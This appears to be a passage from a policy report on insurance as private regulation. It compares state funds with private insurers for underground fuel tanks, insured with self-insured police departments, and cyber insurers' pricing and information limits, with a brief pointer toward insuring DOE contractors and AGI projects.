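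An insurer would also have had its own reasons to object when DOE relaxed its rules. DOE has long required its sites to keep radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable, not just below the legal limit. The board learned of a memorandum in which the energy secretary approved removing this principle from all DOE directives and regulations. It asked for a copy by January 2026 and was still waiting in July. An insurer that paid workers' radiation claims could have asked for the same document before renewing the policy.

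## Underground fuel tanks: state funds compared with private insurers

Fuel stations let researchers compare sites that have a private insurer with sites that don't, which is impossible for nuclear weapons sites because none has an insurer. American law requires the owners of underground fuel tanks to show that they can pay for leaks. In some states the owners buy private insurance, and in others a public fund covers them.

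### Why states covered fuel stations

The federal Environmental Protection Agency's *Semiannual Report of UST Performance Measures* (2026) counts 534,189 underground storage tanks in use at about 190,000 sites, most of them fuel stations. Nearly all tanks installed before 1990 were bare steel, which rusts. A small leak typically cost $60,000 to $100,000 to clean up in the early 1990s, but one that reached groundwater could permanently close a town's wells.

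EPA rules of 1988 required most tank owners to arrange at least $1 million of cover per leak (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011, *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*). Many stations were small businesses that could not afford a large clean-up. Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011), in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, point out that such firms can escape a fine by declaring bankruptcy. The rules, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, exempt state and federal bodies, presumably because a government can always pay. DOE's self-insurance also assumes this.

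Private cover was hard to find. Grist's 2023 article *The hidden cost of gasoline* reports that insurers began dropping tanks from their policies in 1986, and that pollution from fuel stations had bankrupted some insurers. Station owners protested that they could not meet the new requirement, and many states set up funds to cover them.

An owner typically paid the fund $100 a year for each tank, and most of the fund's money came from a tax of about one cent per gallon of fuel. The fee was the same for a rusting tank near a water supply as for a new one with double walls. It was also far below the price of insurance, so nearly every owner in those states used the fund.

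The funds required owners to meet federal technical standards, but officials were reluctant to refuse claims from owners who had not met them. William Foskett of EPA told Yin and colleagues that "assured financing for cleanups is a higher goal than bringing non-compliers to justice". Refusing to pay would punish the careless operator but could leave the pollution in the ground. Congress made a similar choice when it let DOE's indemnity cover gross negligence. In 2007, GAO reported concerns that the funds gave owners less reason to prevent leaks, since owners paid only a small deductible.

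Thirty-five states and territories still had funds that accepted new claims in 2024, according to EPA's *UST and LUST Program Challenges in a Changing Transportation Sector* (2024). In *State of State Funds*, Khuong (2025) put the funds' combined revenue at about $710 million a year.

### How private insurers priced a tank

Private insurers charged according to a tank's age, material, construction and equipment. Yin and colleagues collected 1997 quotes from three insurers for a typical three-tank station.

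| Tanks and equipment | Insurer A | Insurer B | Insurer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 fibreglass, double-walled pipes, automatic monitoring | $1,350 | $825 | $1,320 |
| 1991 coated steel, automatic monitoring | $1,500 | $1,250 | $1,320 |
| 1985 bare steel with rust protection, manual monitoring | $3,500 | $1,500 | $2,563 |
| 1975 bare steel without rust protection, manual monitoring | Refused | $3,800 | $5,610 |

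*Yearly premiums for all three tanks.*

The three insurers disagreed about the 1985 tanks, but all treated the 1975 tanks as a much worse risk. Zurich, a large insurer, also added 10 to 20 percent to the premium after a leak. Some insurers gave owners an incentive to use particular maintenance companies.

These differences were large enough to affect what owners bought. A double-walled tank cost about $3,000 more than a basic single-walled one, but at Zurich's 2004 prices it saved more than $5,300 in premiums over 30 years, after allowing for interest.

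Private insurance also gave owners a reason to replace old tanks sooner. An owner with three 25-year-old tanks could save about $3,300 in premiums by replacing them this year instead of next. Yin and colleagues estimate that bringing a $100,000 replacement forward by a year would cost the owner about $2,700, mainly in interest, which is less than the savings in premiums. An owner covered by a state fund would save nothing in fees, and so would do better to wait.

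### Michigan leaves its fund

Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up almost identical funds in 1988 and 1989. By the mid-1990s, claims had made the Michigan and Illinois funds insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax to rescue its fund. Michigan's legislature, facing public opposition to higher fuel taxes, voted in 1994 to close its fund to new claims. From July 1995, Michigan's tank owners had to find private insurance.

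This gave Yin and colleagues an unusually good comparison. If firms choose their own insurance, the riskiest ones may choose the most generous cover, and researchers can't tell whether the cover made them careless. Here an owner's type of cover depended on the state it operated in. Michigan had also expected more leaks than its neighbours when it closed the fund, so it did not close it because the problem was already disappearing.

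The researchers used state records of about 236,000 tanks and of every reported leak or spill from 1990 to 2003. They calculated the share of sites with a leak each year, counting both open and closed sites, and compared the change in Michigan with the change in the other two states. They left 1995 out of the averages because Michigan switched halfway through that year.

| | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1990–94 | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1996–2003 | Reduction | Percentage reduction |
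|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 6.51 | 2.56 | 3.95 | 61% |
| Illinois | 5.23 | 2.82 | 2.42 | 46% |
| Indiana | 3.62 | 1.84 | 1.77 | 49% |

*Reductions are calculated from unrounded rates.*

Leaks became rarer everywhere as owners replaced old tanks to meet federal standards. But Michigan's rate fell by 1.53 more leaks per 100 sites than Illinois's, a difference equal to 23 percent of Michigan's original rate. Across Michigan's roughly 26,000 sites, that meant about 400 fewer leaks a year, or 3,200 over eight years. Clean-ups cost an average of $125,000 each, so Michigan avoided spending about $400 million.

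The estimate depends partly on whether one compares absolute or percentage declines. Michigan started with more leaks than Illinois, so the same percentage decline would have prevented more leaks there. If Michigan's rate had fallen by 46 percent, as Illinois's did, it would have ended at 3.50 leaks per 100 sites instead of 2.56. On that basis, Michigan avoided about 2,000 leaks and $245 million in costs, which is still a large effect.

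### Replacing tanks and closing stations

About two-thirds of the stations in each of Michigan and Illinois closed during the period, so Michigan did not improve more simply by losing a larger share of its stations. But the stations that closed in Michigan had been more prone to leaks than those that closed in Illinois, which accounts for about half of Michigan's extra improvement.

The other half came from sites that stayed open throughout. Their leak rate fell from 8.08 to 3.51 per 100 sites in Michigan, but only from 6.27 to 3.72 in Illinois. Michigan's sites also reduced their number of tanks by 16 percent, while the number hardly changed in Illinois and Indiana. The average number of tanks more than 20 years old stayed level at the Michigan sites but rose by 31 percent in Illinois and 15 percent in Indiana.

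One would expect this if premiums had made old tanks expensive to keep. But the evidence is indirect, because Yin and colleagues had no records of which owners bought better equipment or maintained it more carefully.

Federal rules gave owners until December 1998 to protect old tanks against rust. The number of open sites in Illinois and Indiana dropped abruptly in 1999, whereas Michigan's declined steadily from 1995. This timing also suggests that owners covered by a state fund kept substandard tanks until the deadline, while many in Michigan dealt with theirs earlier.

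### Other explanations

Yin and colleagues doubt that Michigan's tanks leaked as much as before and that owners simply reported fewer leaks now that a leak raised their premiums. Owners who hid a leak risked a fine of $11,000 a day and the loss of their insurance, and regulators checked for leaks whenever an owner removed a tank. Buyers also normally tested the soil before purchasing a station. A 20 percent surcharge on three old tanks would cost less than $1,000 a year, far less than a $125,000 clean-up that the insurer would pay for. EPA officials told the researchers they had no evidence of a difference in reporting, although the researchers could not rule one out.

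Owners may also have rushed to report leaks before the fund closed, which would have made the earlier period look worse. Leaving out 1995 removes part of any such rush, but it could have begun in 1994, after the legislature's vote. A rush is unlikely to explain the whole result, because Michigan's rate was above Illinois's in every year from 1990 to 1995 and below it in most later years.

Michigan's tanks were also older, with a median age of 14 years in 1990, compared with 11 in Illinois and 10 in Indiana. The federal deadline may therefore have helped Michigan more, which is a good reason to prefer the lower estimate of 2,000 leaks.

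Installation dates were missing for 14 percent of tanks in Michigan, 53 percent in Illinois and 64 percent in Indiana, so the researchers had to estimate which of these tanks were in use each year. The missing dates matter more for the findings about tank ages and sites that stayed open than for the total number of leaks. The researchers used Indiana only as supporting evidence because its surviving records seemed to cover too few old tanks. For the sites that stayed open, they repeated the calculation with the doubtful cases included and got similar results.

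A harder problem is that Michigan was the only one of the three states to change its system. The study's margins of error allow for misrecorded leaks, but not for another event in Michigan at about the same time, such as a change in its clean-up policy. Yin and colleagues therefore called for other researchers to repeat the study in the nine states that had closed their funds after Michigan did.

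### Michigan's return to public cover

Michigan went back to a state fund in December 2014. The Arab American News reported that the state's petroleum association had helped develop the law, which would save station owners thousands of dollars a year. If flat-fee cover makes owners careless, leaks in Michigan should have risen since then relative to leaks in states that kept private insurance.

The new fund differs from the old one, though. According to the Michigan Legislature's *Underground Storage Tanks* (2015), owners must pay the first $50,000 of each claim. Those with fewer than eight tanks can reduce this to $15,000 by paying $500 a year per tank. The fund also rejects claims for leaks caused by deliberate violations. An owner who pays the full deductible on a $125,000 clean-up covers 40 percent of the bill, and so still has a good reason to prevent leaks. But the fund charges no more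 for an old tank than for a new one.

Current inspection figures cannot settle the question. In the year to March 2026, 20 percent of recently inspected sites in Michigan met all the main technical requirements, as did 75 percent in Illinois and 19 percent in Indiana. EPA notes that some states inspect at random while others target sites with known problems, so the figures are not comparable.

Private insurance has become harder to buy for old tanks. EPA estimated in 2024 that about 275,000 tanks were at least 30 years old, and reported that some owners could not find affordable cover for them. An owner without cover cannot legally operate, and may abandon a leaking tank, leaving the public to clean it up. High premiums can lead owners to stop using bad tanks, but they don't guarantee that anyone will pay to remove them.

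Washington state tried a compromise between public and private cover. According to *Don't let oil industry skate on leaking tanks' costs*, an editorial in the local Daily Herald, the state began reinsuring $925,000 of each $1 million private policy in 1990. The insurer had at most $75,000 at stake, so it had little reason to worry about the worst leaks. In 2023, as insurers grew more reluctant to insure tanks, the state adopted fully public cover.

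Public cover can be priced by risk. The State of Utah's *2025 Actuarial Report* (2025) records an average of about nine new claims a year since 2021, from some 3,060 tanks, and projects a cost of about $259,000 per claim. That works out at around $730 per tank a year. A fund with such records could charge more for tanks that leak more often, though Yin and colleagues knew of no state that considered even a tank's past leaks when setting prices. A 1991 law required the federal government to base each bank's deposit insurance premium on the bank's risk, and the government could in principle set a fee for a contractor's indemnity in the same way.

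### From fuel tanks to contractors

Michigan's experience is relevant to DOE because it shows the effect of prices more than of inspections. Insurers could set most of a premium from facts on an application form. Michigan and Illinois both had state inspectors, who visited similar shares of tanks, so the main difference after 1995 was that a risky tank cost its owner more in Michigan. DOE's sites also have public inspectors but no premium. The tank study suggests that charging owners for risk can improve safety even where the government already inspects.

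However, the study compared private insurance with a flat-fee public fund, not with having no cover, so it cannot show that insurance had a net regulatory effect in Trout's sense. The comparison with public cover is more useful for DOE, which already covers its contractors.

The incentives would also be weaker at a DOE site than at a fuel station. Station owners paid their own premiums and could close a station that was no longer worth insuring. DOE expected to reimburse its contractors' premiums, and the government would be unlikely to close its only plant for a particular weapon over a high premium.

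Tank insurers also had plenty of claims to learn from. Suppose an insurer covers 5,000 stations with old tanks, of which 4 percent leak each year, and 5,000 with new tanks, of which 2 percent leak. It can expect about 200 claims from the first group and 100 from the second. That gap is too large to be chance, so one year of claims is enough to show that the insurer should charge more to cover old tanks. Weapons plants are few, differ greatly from one another and rarely have serious accidents, so an insurer would have to set their premiums by judgment, as ANI does for reactors.

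The risk of an AGI project would be even harder to price. An insurer would have no past AGI accidents to study and would not know which features of a project, if any, predict an accident as reliably as a tank's age predicts a leak.

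## Police departments: insured towns and self-insured cities

Unlike a fuel station, a police department is part of a government, as the Department of Energy is. When officers injure someone unlawfully, the public usually pays. Many American towns buy insurance against the resulting claims, while most large cities pay them directly.

Police officers almost never pay civil rights awards themselves. *How Governments Pay* (Schwartz, 2016) reports that officers in 81 agencies paid 0.02 percent of the more than $735 million awarded over six years. Their employers indemnified them for the rest.

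Small towns generally buy a commercial policy or join a municipal pool, which collects premiums from its member governments and pays claims against them. Pools spread after commercial insurance for governments largely disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. The League of Minnesota Cities runs a pool that covers almost every city in the state except a couple of large ones. Experts told Schwartz that places with more than 100,000 residents are more likely to self-insure, though some buy insurance for very large claims.

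### How insurers influence the police

The main study of these insurers is legal scholar John Rappaport's *How Private Insurers Regulate Public Police* (2017), which draws on more than thirty interviews and on insurance documents that legal scholars had not used before. The policies often cover deliberate acts such as assault, so the moral hazard could be serious, but Rappaport found that insurers also do a lot to prevent claims.

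Rappaport's summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2016) describes insurers' methods. Insurers help departments write their rules, and one large company, Travelers, has a pamphlet on how to conduct a lawful strip search. Insurers also provide training and subsidise simulators in which officers practise deciding whether to use force. They read internal records and ride along on patrol. One insurer sent representatives incognito to bars where officers drink, to listen to gossip.

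Some insurers also press departments to correct or dismiss particular officers, and departments have dismissed officers of every rank, including chiefs, at an insurer's demand. An insurer can raise the premium or withdraw coverage if a department ignores the insurer's advice. One insurer told Rappaport that before raising a premium he would phone the city manager, hoping the manager would call the police chief. In an interview for the University of Chicago Law School, Rappaport described this as a chain with many links, because the officers on the street do not pay the premium.

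According to Schwartz, an Idaho pool that insures almost every local government in the state set eight requirements for county jails, including a policy on strip searches and a minimum of two officers on duty at all times. It told counties it would cut their coverage from $3 million to $1 million if they did not comply. Thirty-six of the 44 counties complied. The other eight were mostly small and remote, and old buildings or a shortage of staff seemed to keep them from complying.

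An insurer can also strengthen a chief who already wants reform. In Irwindale, California, officers threatened a vote of no confidence when their chief, Miranda, planned to bring in a deputy from outside. Connecticut Public (2019) reported that the town's insurer, which had been paying most of the legal bills for a series of scandals, then threatened to cancel the town's coverage unless the department improved. The threat gave Miranda an argument for reform that did not depend on winning over the officers.

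Insurers monitor the smallest towns least. A small premium does not pay for much inspection, and a department with few claims gives an insurer little basis for adjusting the premium. Some of these towns also have policies that cover claims from the first dollar, so they do not even pay a deductible.

### Maywood loses its insurance

Maywood, a city of about one square mile near Los Angeles, shows what can happen when an insurance pool withdraws. In 2008 its police faced 14 misconduct lawsuits, according to Bayles, a reporter for the legal news service Law360. The following year California's attorney general found a pattern of excessive force. By 2010 the city's litigation costs had passed $12 million.

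The city belonged to an insurance pool, the California Joint Powers Insurance Authority. Law360's *When Cops Get Sued, Can Insurers Force Reforms?* reports that the pool first drew up an improvement plan and set conditions for further coverage. A pool executive said the pool initially worried about the cost of police claims, then about the city's whole management after the council fired an administrator who was open to reform.

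In June 2010 the pool announced that it would end Maywood's liability and workers' compensation cover on 1 July. Insurance Journal reported that the pool cited two recent police shootings and the city's failure to hire a new city manager. A candidate offered the job in February had declined after residents warned of the city's history of corruption. The cancellation then deterred another candidate.

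Maywood's interim manager contacted nine municipal insurers. She said, according to InsuranceNewsNet, that coverage would cost $1.3 million a year, with a $2 million deductible, and that closing the police department would not reduce the price. But a councilman told Police Magazine that nobody would insure the city while it kept its police. The city decided it could not continue to employ people without insurance.

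On 1 July 2010, Maywood disbanded its 86-year-old police force. It laid off nearly 100 city workers in all, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Maywood, a quiet changing of the guard*. The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department took over policing, and the neighbouring city of Bell took over most other services. A month later, Police Magazine's *L.A. Sheriff Finds Unpursued Cases In Maywood* (2010) reported that deputies had found more than 80 reports of suspected child abuse that the old force had apparently not investigated.

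The pool had more power over Maywood than American Nuclear Insurers has over a reactor, because the city closed its police force once the cover ended. The threat to end cover was credible partly because another force could police the city. Schwartz describes similar closures in Pennsylvania, Louisiana and Ohio, where neighbouring or county forces took over, but no neighbouring force could easily do the same in Chicago.

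Closing the department protected the pool's other members from Maywood's claims, but it did not necessarily give residents better policing. In 2013 the federal Justice Department found that deputies at some of the sheriff's department's stations had engaged in a pattern of unlawful searches and unreasonable force. The sheriff's department also belonged to a self-insured county, so the force policing Maywood no longer had an outside insurer.

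### Who does the insurer's work in a large city

The 62 largest police agencies in Schwartz's study all belonged to governments that self-insured, meaning they paid at least the first $250,000 of any claim. Many of these governments employ risk managers, who track claims and may work out how much each department should contribute to a central fund. Lawyers and elected officials usually review large settlements.

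Los Angeles County has one of the more thorough systems for checking its sheriff's department. The department pays settlements from its own budget and needs the county board's approval for any above $100,000. For each settlement above $20,000, it must write a plan explaining what went wrong and how it will prevent a repeat. Outside reviewers, and more recently an inspector general, have reported on the department's failings for decades. The Justice Department still found serious misconduct, so these checks were not enough.

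The Justice Department can sue a city over a pattern of police misconduct, and cities often settle by agreeing to reforms that a court supervises. A judge can then order changes, which neither a city risk manager nor the federal board that inspects nuclear weapons sites can do. But the department steps in only after serious misconduct has come to light, and whether it does depends on who is in power. Clark (2026) notes in *Municipal Liability Insurance as Police Oversight* that the department recently rescinded several of its findings against police departments.

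### Payments that do not reach the police

A self-insured city loses money when its police injure someone, but the police department may not. Twenty-six of the 62 largest agencies contributed nothing to settlements. The other 36 contributed in some form, but many got the money back. Schwartz concluded that lawsuits had no financial effect on at least 60 percent of the 62.

| Agency | Yearly budget for claims | Average yearly payouts | Who covered the excess |
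|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago Police Department | $16.5 million | More than $52 million | The city |
| Boston Police Department | $1.3 million | About $3.9 million | The city |
| Columbus Police Department | $225,000 | More than $475,000 | The police if they had a surplus, otherwise the city |
| Illinois State Police | $50,000 | About $3 million | Usually the police |

*Figures from Schwartz for various years between 2012 and 2014, or for the study period. Boston's payouts are calculated from the statement that they were three times the budget.*

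Preventing a $5 million claim would not have given Chicago's police department $5 million more to spend on policing, because the department could not use money left over from its claims budget and the city paid whatever exceeded it. A city spokesman told Schwartz that lawsuits did not force the police to cut overtime or equipment. A former city attorney said money for police lawsuits had instead come at the expense of screening poor children for lead poisoning.

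Some cities charge their police a premium that rises with claims, as an insurer would, but remove the incentive to reduce claims by also giving them the money for the premium. Raleigh, North Carolina, did this "dollar for dollar", much as the Department of Energy expected to do for its contractors.

City leaders could refuse to cover a department's overruns, but they would risk leaving the public with fewer police. An official in San Francisco told Schwartz that the police know the city has set money aside for overruns and will have to pay. An outside insurer can make a more believable threat because it does not have to keep the streets safe. Charging a department for its claims has some value even if the city refunds the money, because it shows managers and councillors what the department costs.

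Some agencies do bear losses from claims. To pay them, the Minnesota State Patrol postponed hiring and equipment purchases, and the Illinois State Police used money meant for cars and computers. When Illinois needed extra money for a $40 million wrongful conviction settlement, the agency had to explain to legislators what it had changed since.

It is unclear how much police agencies' behaviour improves when they pay claims from their own budgets. Schwartz asked officials in five agencies that did. Two said it encouraged them to prevent claims, and three said they would take the same precautions anyway. Albuquerque's police paid an average of 6.66 percent of their budget into the city's risk fund, the highest share among four agencies Schwartz compared. But in 2014 the Justice Department found that Albuquerque's police had a pattern of using excessive force.

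### Evidence on misconduct

No study has shown whether insured departments commit less misconduct than self-insured ones. Rappaport said there were too few data to prove that insurance had reduced misconduct claims. The largest agencies are all self-insured, and large cities differ from small towns in crime, population and police pay, so a simple comparison cannot separate the effect of insurance from that of city size. Of the 38 smaller places Schwartz studied, 17 were self-insured and 21 had outside cover, so researchers could in principle compare towns of similar size. But departments record complaints and uses of force differently, so one that makes it easy to complain can look worse than one that turns people away.

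The best quantitative evidence on a change of insurance comes from Vallejo, California. Vallejo belonged to an insurance pool that set contributions mainly by payroll, not by each member's claims. By 2017, settlements over Vallejo's police made up more than 28 percent of the pool's payouts. The pool decided to make Vallejo pay the first $2.5 million of each claim, up from $500,000. In July 2018 Vallejo left for another public insurance organisation that bought cover on the market and offered training. Vallejo's yearly contribution rose from about $392,000 to $853,000, its new deductible was $2 million, and it hired a risk manager.

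Clark used records from 893 other California agencies to estimate how many violent crimes Vallejo's police would have solved if the city had not changed its insurance cover. The police had earlier solved an average of 34 a month, and from about eight months after the change they solved roughly 30 more a month than estimated. When Clark repeated the calculation for 248 agencies that had not changed their cover, only one showed a larger effect. Outside complaints against Vallejo's officers also fell from 34 in 2018 to 11 in 2019, while investigations the department started rose from 6 to 12.

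A department can solve more crimes without committing less misconduct, and the complaint figures cover only two years. Vallejo's police also solved about 11 fewer crimes a month than expected in the year before the switch. Clark argues that this makes the estimate conservative, but a department in an unusually bad year might have recovered without the switch.

Even if the change did improve policing, the insurer may not be the reason. Vallejo's deductible was four times what the city had previously paid on each claim, so it was bearing more of its own losses. The result could therefore support making governments pay for their mistakes, with or without an insurer. Clark accepts that the study cannot separate the effects of the deductible, the premium, the insurer's oversight and the new risk manager.

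Rappaport suggests that states could require every police force to buy insurance if further research finds that it reduces misconduct. A softer rule would let a city self-insure if it proved it had an adequate programme for preventing claims.

### Lower payouts and less harm

An insurer's interest in paying less only partly overlaps with what the public wants from the police. An unlawful search can humiliate someone without leading to a large award, so an insurer has little reason to prevent it. Insurers also care about claims that have nothing to do with how officers treat the public. When an insurer raised the premium for the police in Lincoln Heights, Ohio, to more than 10 percent of their budget, the lawsuits behind the increase included wage disputes as well as alleged wrongful arrests.

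An insurer can also save money on a particular case if nobody discovers an officer's misconduct. But Rappaport doubts that secrecy helps insurers in the long run, because officers who escape consequences may cause more claims.

Payouts are a poor measure of police behaviour because they also depend on lawyers, judges and juries. Ouss and Rappaport (2020), in *Is Police Behavior Getting Worse?*, examined 23 years of claims against about 350 agencies that shared one insurer. Over the last decade of that period, lawsuits and payouts rose while the number of insurance claims fell. The fall in claims is encouraging, but without a comparison group it does not show that the insurer caused it.

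The insurer's interests and the public's are closest when police shoot or beat someone, because the injury is obvious and the award can be large. They are further apart for wrongful convictions, which are rare and may not lead to a claim until long after the police coerced a confession or mishandled a witness. These claims can be enormous, and departments can reduce the risk by filming interrogations, but Rappaport knew of no insurer that charged departments more if they didn't.

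## Cyber insurance: insurers that monitored little

Cyber insurers rarely examine their clients' computers closely, whereas police insurers sometimes ride along on patrol. Cyber insurance covers a firm's costs, including lawsuits, after hackers steal its data or shut down its systems. Worldwide premiums reached nearly $15 billion in 2024, according to NAIC's *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2025), which American insurance regulators publish. If insurers did little for safety in a market this large, little safety may be lost when the government covers a contractor itself.

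### The general case against relying on insurers

The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argued in 2022 that people expect too much of insurers as private regulators. In their view, deductibles, inspections and conditions mostly limit the carelessness that insurance causes. Suppose a firm with a 2% chance of an accident each year buys cover and grows careless, which raises the chance to 3%. Its insurer then inspects the firm and brings the chance down to 2.5%. The public would still have been safer if the firm had never bought the policy.

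To get the risk below 2%, the insurer would have to know which precautions work, profit from requiring them, and have enough power over the client to insist. Abraham and Schwarcz doubt that insurers often meet all three conditions.

Insurers struggle to profit from making clients safer because competitors can take the benefit. Suppose an insurer spends $50,000 finding out how to make a client safer and cuts the client's expected claims by $30,000 a year. When the policy expires a year later, a rival that spent nothing can offer the client a premium $30,000 lower, so the first insurer never recovers the remaining $20,000. Trout, who is more hopeful about insurers, accepts this argument and adds that a client who has become safer may stop buying insurance altogether.

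Trout also cites several kinds of insurance with a poor record. Insurers that cover company directors often do little to prevent corporate wrongdoing, and those that cover employers against discrimination claims mostly coach them to avoid lawsuits. The evidence is mixed even for car insurance, one of the best cases for insurers. One study found strong signs of moral hazard among insured drivers. In another, drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount became 30 percent safer.

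### How insurers priced the risk of hacking

Cyber insurance grew out of privacy law. In 2002 California became the first state to require companies to report thefts of personal data, and customers who learned of a theft could sue. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) cites a 2015 study that put a hacked company's average legal costs at $1.07 million, slightly more than the cost of detecting and investigating the theft. Insurers therefore had good reason to worry about lawsuits as well as security.

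In October 2012 the Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand the cyber insurance market. Officials hoped that insurers would learn from claims which security measures worked and give discounts to firms that adopted them. Insurers could also revise their terms every year, whereas a regulator might take many years to write one rule. Ben-Shahar and Logue made much the same argument for insurers that year.

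The cyber insurance market grew, but Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that it did little to strengthen security. Most insurers set premiums by a company's revenue and industry. Two retailers of the same size could pay about the same even if one protected its customers' data much better, so neither would save much on its premium by improving its security.

Insurers priced this way partly because security is hard to judge from outside. A large company may run thousands of programs and devices, and finding the weak points takes expert testing. Instead of testing, most insurers sent long questionnaires about topics like encryption and software updates. A company could truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, even if it had forgotten to turn it on for some old accounts. The insurer would not learn about the gap from the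 form, and a hacker might need only one such account to get in.

Insurers could have paid for better tests. But brokers and clients pressed them to keep assessments light, and an insurer that insisted on an intrusive one risked losing the customer (Schwarcz and Wolff 2025, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*). American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) has no competitors, so it does not face this pressure.

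Hackers also change their methods, so last year's claims don't reliably predict next year's. In 2019 and 2020 insurers failed to foresee a surge in ransomware, in which hackers lock a company's files and demand money to release them. They then doubled or tripled many clients' premiums. Insurers can keep using a fuel tank's age to predict leaks, by contrast, because the way tanks rust doesn't change.

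### Why insurers learned little from claims

Insurers had many attacks to learn from, since lawyers coordinated the response to more than 4,000 cyber incidents in 2018. But the lawyers often made sure nobody wrote down what had gone wrong.

A hacked company typically hires a lawyer, often from a list its insurer supplies, and the lawyer hires technical investigators. This arrangement helps keep the findings confidential if customers sue. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on more than sixty interviews with lawyers, investigators, insurers and regulators. None of the 23 lawyers interviewed always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half routinely told them not to. Lawyers who specialised in these cases and got much of their work from insurers were particularly likely to insist that investigators not write one. One investigator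 estimated that lawyers requested a formal report in fewer than 5 percent of cases.

The lawyers had good reason to fear that written recommendations would be used against their clients in court. One described a client who receives nine recommendations, follows three, and is then hacked through a weakness that one of the other six would have fixed. Anyone suing the client could show that it had ignored its own expert. Many lawyers had become more cautious after two court decisions made them doubt that they could keep such reports secret.

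Without a report, a company's technical staff may find it harder to get money for repairs, and investigators said advice became garbled when lawyers passed it on. Some lawyers were least willing to ask for a report when a company's security was very poor, so the worst failures could be the least documented.

Insurers almost never received written findings. They usually got only a phone call, and an insurance broker said that lawyers who showed slides would not let insurers photograph them. Insurers accepted this partly because they would have to pay if a leaked report helped customers win a lawsuit, and partly because they feared losing business. One insurer admitted that most insurers did not know how to read a technical report.

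Secrecy also weakens one of the cheapest tools Ben-Shahar and Logue describe, the threat to refuse payment to customers who lied on their applications. An insurer that never sees the investigators' findings may not discover the lie. Some lawyers said they withheld documents partly because the insurer could use them to deny the claim or raise the premium.

The interviews took place in late 2021 and early 2022, when some insurers were already becoming more demanding. One foreign insurer refused to pay a claim until it saw the report, and the client handed it over. Another had drafted a policy that would require clients to share every report, but was not yet pressing them to accept it. Insurers could therefore get better information when they were willing to upset a customer.

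In 2022 Congress passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents to the government. Schwarcz and Wolff think such reporting could have begun twenty years earlier if regulators had not expected insurers to collect the information.

### Conditions in place of discounts

Trout's account is more favourable. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells insurance for AI, but says the company did not fund the article. The Centre for the Governance of AI and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative supported the research.

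Trout accepts that insurers struggle to price each client's security, but points out that they can influence clients in other ways. Many insurers now refuse to cover companies that don't use multi-factor authentication. This can work even if every client pays the same premium. In the first section's example, a flat premium gave the firm no reason to adopt a $3 million precaution. If the law required the firm to have insurance, and the insurer made the precaution a condition of cover, the firm would have to adopt it.

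Schwarcz and Wolff acknowledge these conditions but doubt that insurers know which ones matter most or can check that clients keep to them. The conditions can still be useful, since a company that protects most of its accounts is probably safer than one that protects none. But neither Trout nor Schwarcz and Wolff measure how many attacks the conditions have prevented, and some companies would have adopted the same protections anyway after seeing what ransomware did to others.

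Trout also argues that crude pricing has some value. When premiums depend on revenue and industry, a company pays more as it expands or enters a riskier business, so it may do less of the risky activity even if it is no more careful. This effect is probably small for hacking, because few companies would put less of their business online to save on premiums. Trout reports that cyber premiums typically range from 0.05 to 0.5 percent of the policy limit, so $10 million of cover would cost $5,000 to $50,000 a year.

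### What a loss ratio can show

Trout's main evidence that insurers understand hacking is their loss ratio, the claims they pay as a percentage of the premiums they earn. Insurers usually aim for 40 to 60 percent and use the rest for expenses and profit. A ratio above 90 percent suggests they charged too little or had an unusually bad year, and one below 40 percent suggests they charged too much.

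In 2017 the malware programs WannaCry and NotPetya spread worldwide and caused about $3 billion in insured losses. Cyber insurers' loss ratio that year was 32.4 percent, lower than in previous years. Only about 5 percent of insurers that wrote the largest and most complex policies from 2015 to 2017 had loss ratios above 100 percent. Trout concludes that insurers had priced in major attacks.

The 2017 ratio of 32.4 percent is less impressive than it looks. By Trout's standard, a ratio that low suggests that insurers were charging too much. Some of the $3 billion probably fell on ordinary property insurance, which the ratio leaves out. Many cyber policies have low limits or exclude catastrophes such as attacks by foreign states, so the ratio may be low partly because insurers had avoided the worst risks.

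Loss ratios jumped in 2020 and 2021. Trout blames the pandemic, which sent employees home to work on poorly protected systems. That is probably part of the explanation, but Schwarcz and Wolff say the ransomware surge began in 2019, before the pandemic.

Insurers recovered quickly after raising their prices. The American Academy of Actuaries puts the average American loss ratio between 40 and 50 percent for 2022 to 2024. Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (2026) reports that it rose to 53 percent in 2025 while insurers kept cutting prices to compete. A ratio of 53 percent is still within the normal range.

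These figures show that insurers as a group have usually charged enough to cover their claims, but not that clients became safer. In the hypothetical example below, an insurer has 1,000 clients, and each successful attack costs it $1 million. Each year, a careful client has a 1% chance of a successful attack and a careless one has 3%.

| Clients | Attacks a year | Claims | Premium per client | Total premiums | Loss ratio |
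|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All careful | 10 | $10 million | $20,000 | $20 million | 50% |
| Half careful, half careless | 20 | $20 million | $40,000 | $40 million | 50% |
| All careless | 30 | $30 million | $60,000 | $60 million | 50% |

*The insurer sets the same premium for every client, at twice the average expected claim.*

The loss ratio is the same in every row, although careless clients suffer three times as many attacks as careful ones. The insurer also has the most left over for expenses and profit when everyone is careless. Some scholars suspect that insurers deliberately let risks grow to increase demand for their policies, though others dispute this. Trout accepts that industry-wide ratios are little help in judging whether insurers price each client correctly.

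Insurers have sometimes estimated a rare danger better than the government did. A 1981 study calculated from nuclear premiums that insurers expected serious damage to a reactor's core about once in every 400 years of operation, while a government report had estimated once in 20,000 years. According to Trout, a 1992 review of actual accidents found that the insurers had been closer. The insurers may just have been cautious, but the result suggests that an insurer doesn't need a long record of claims to set a reasonable average price. Rewarding safer reactors is harder, because the insurer must also know how reactors differ.

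### The same problems with AI

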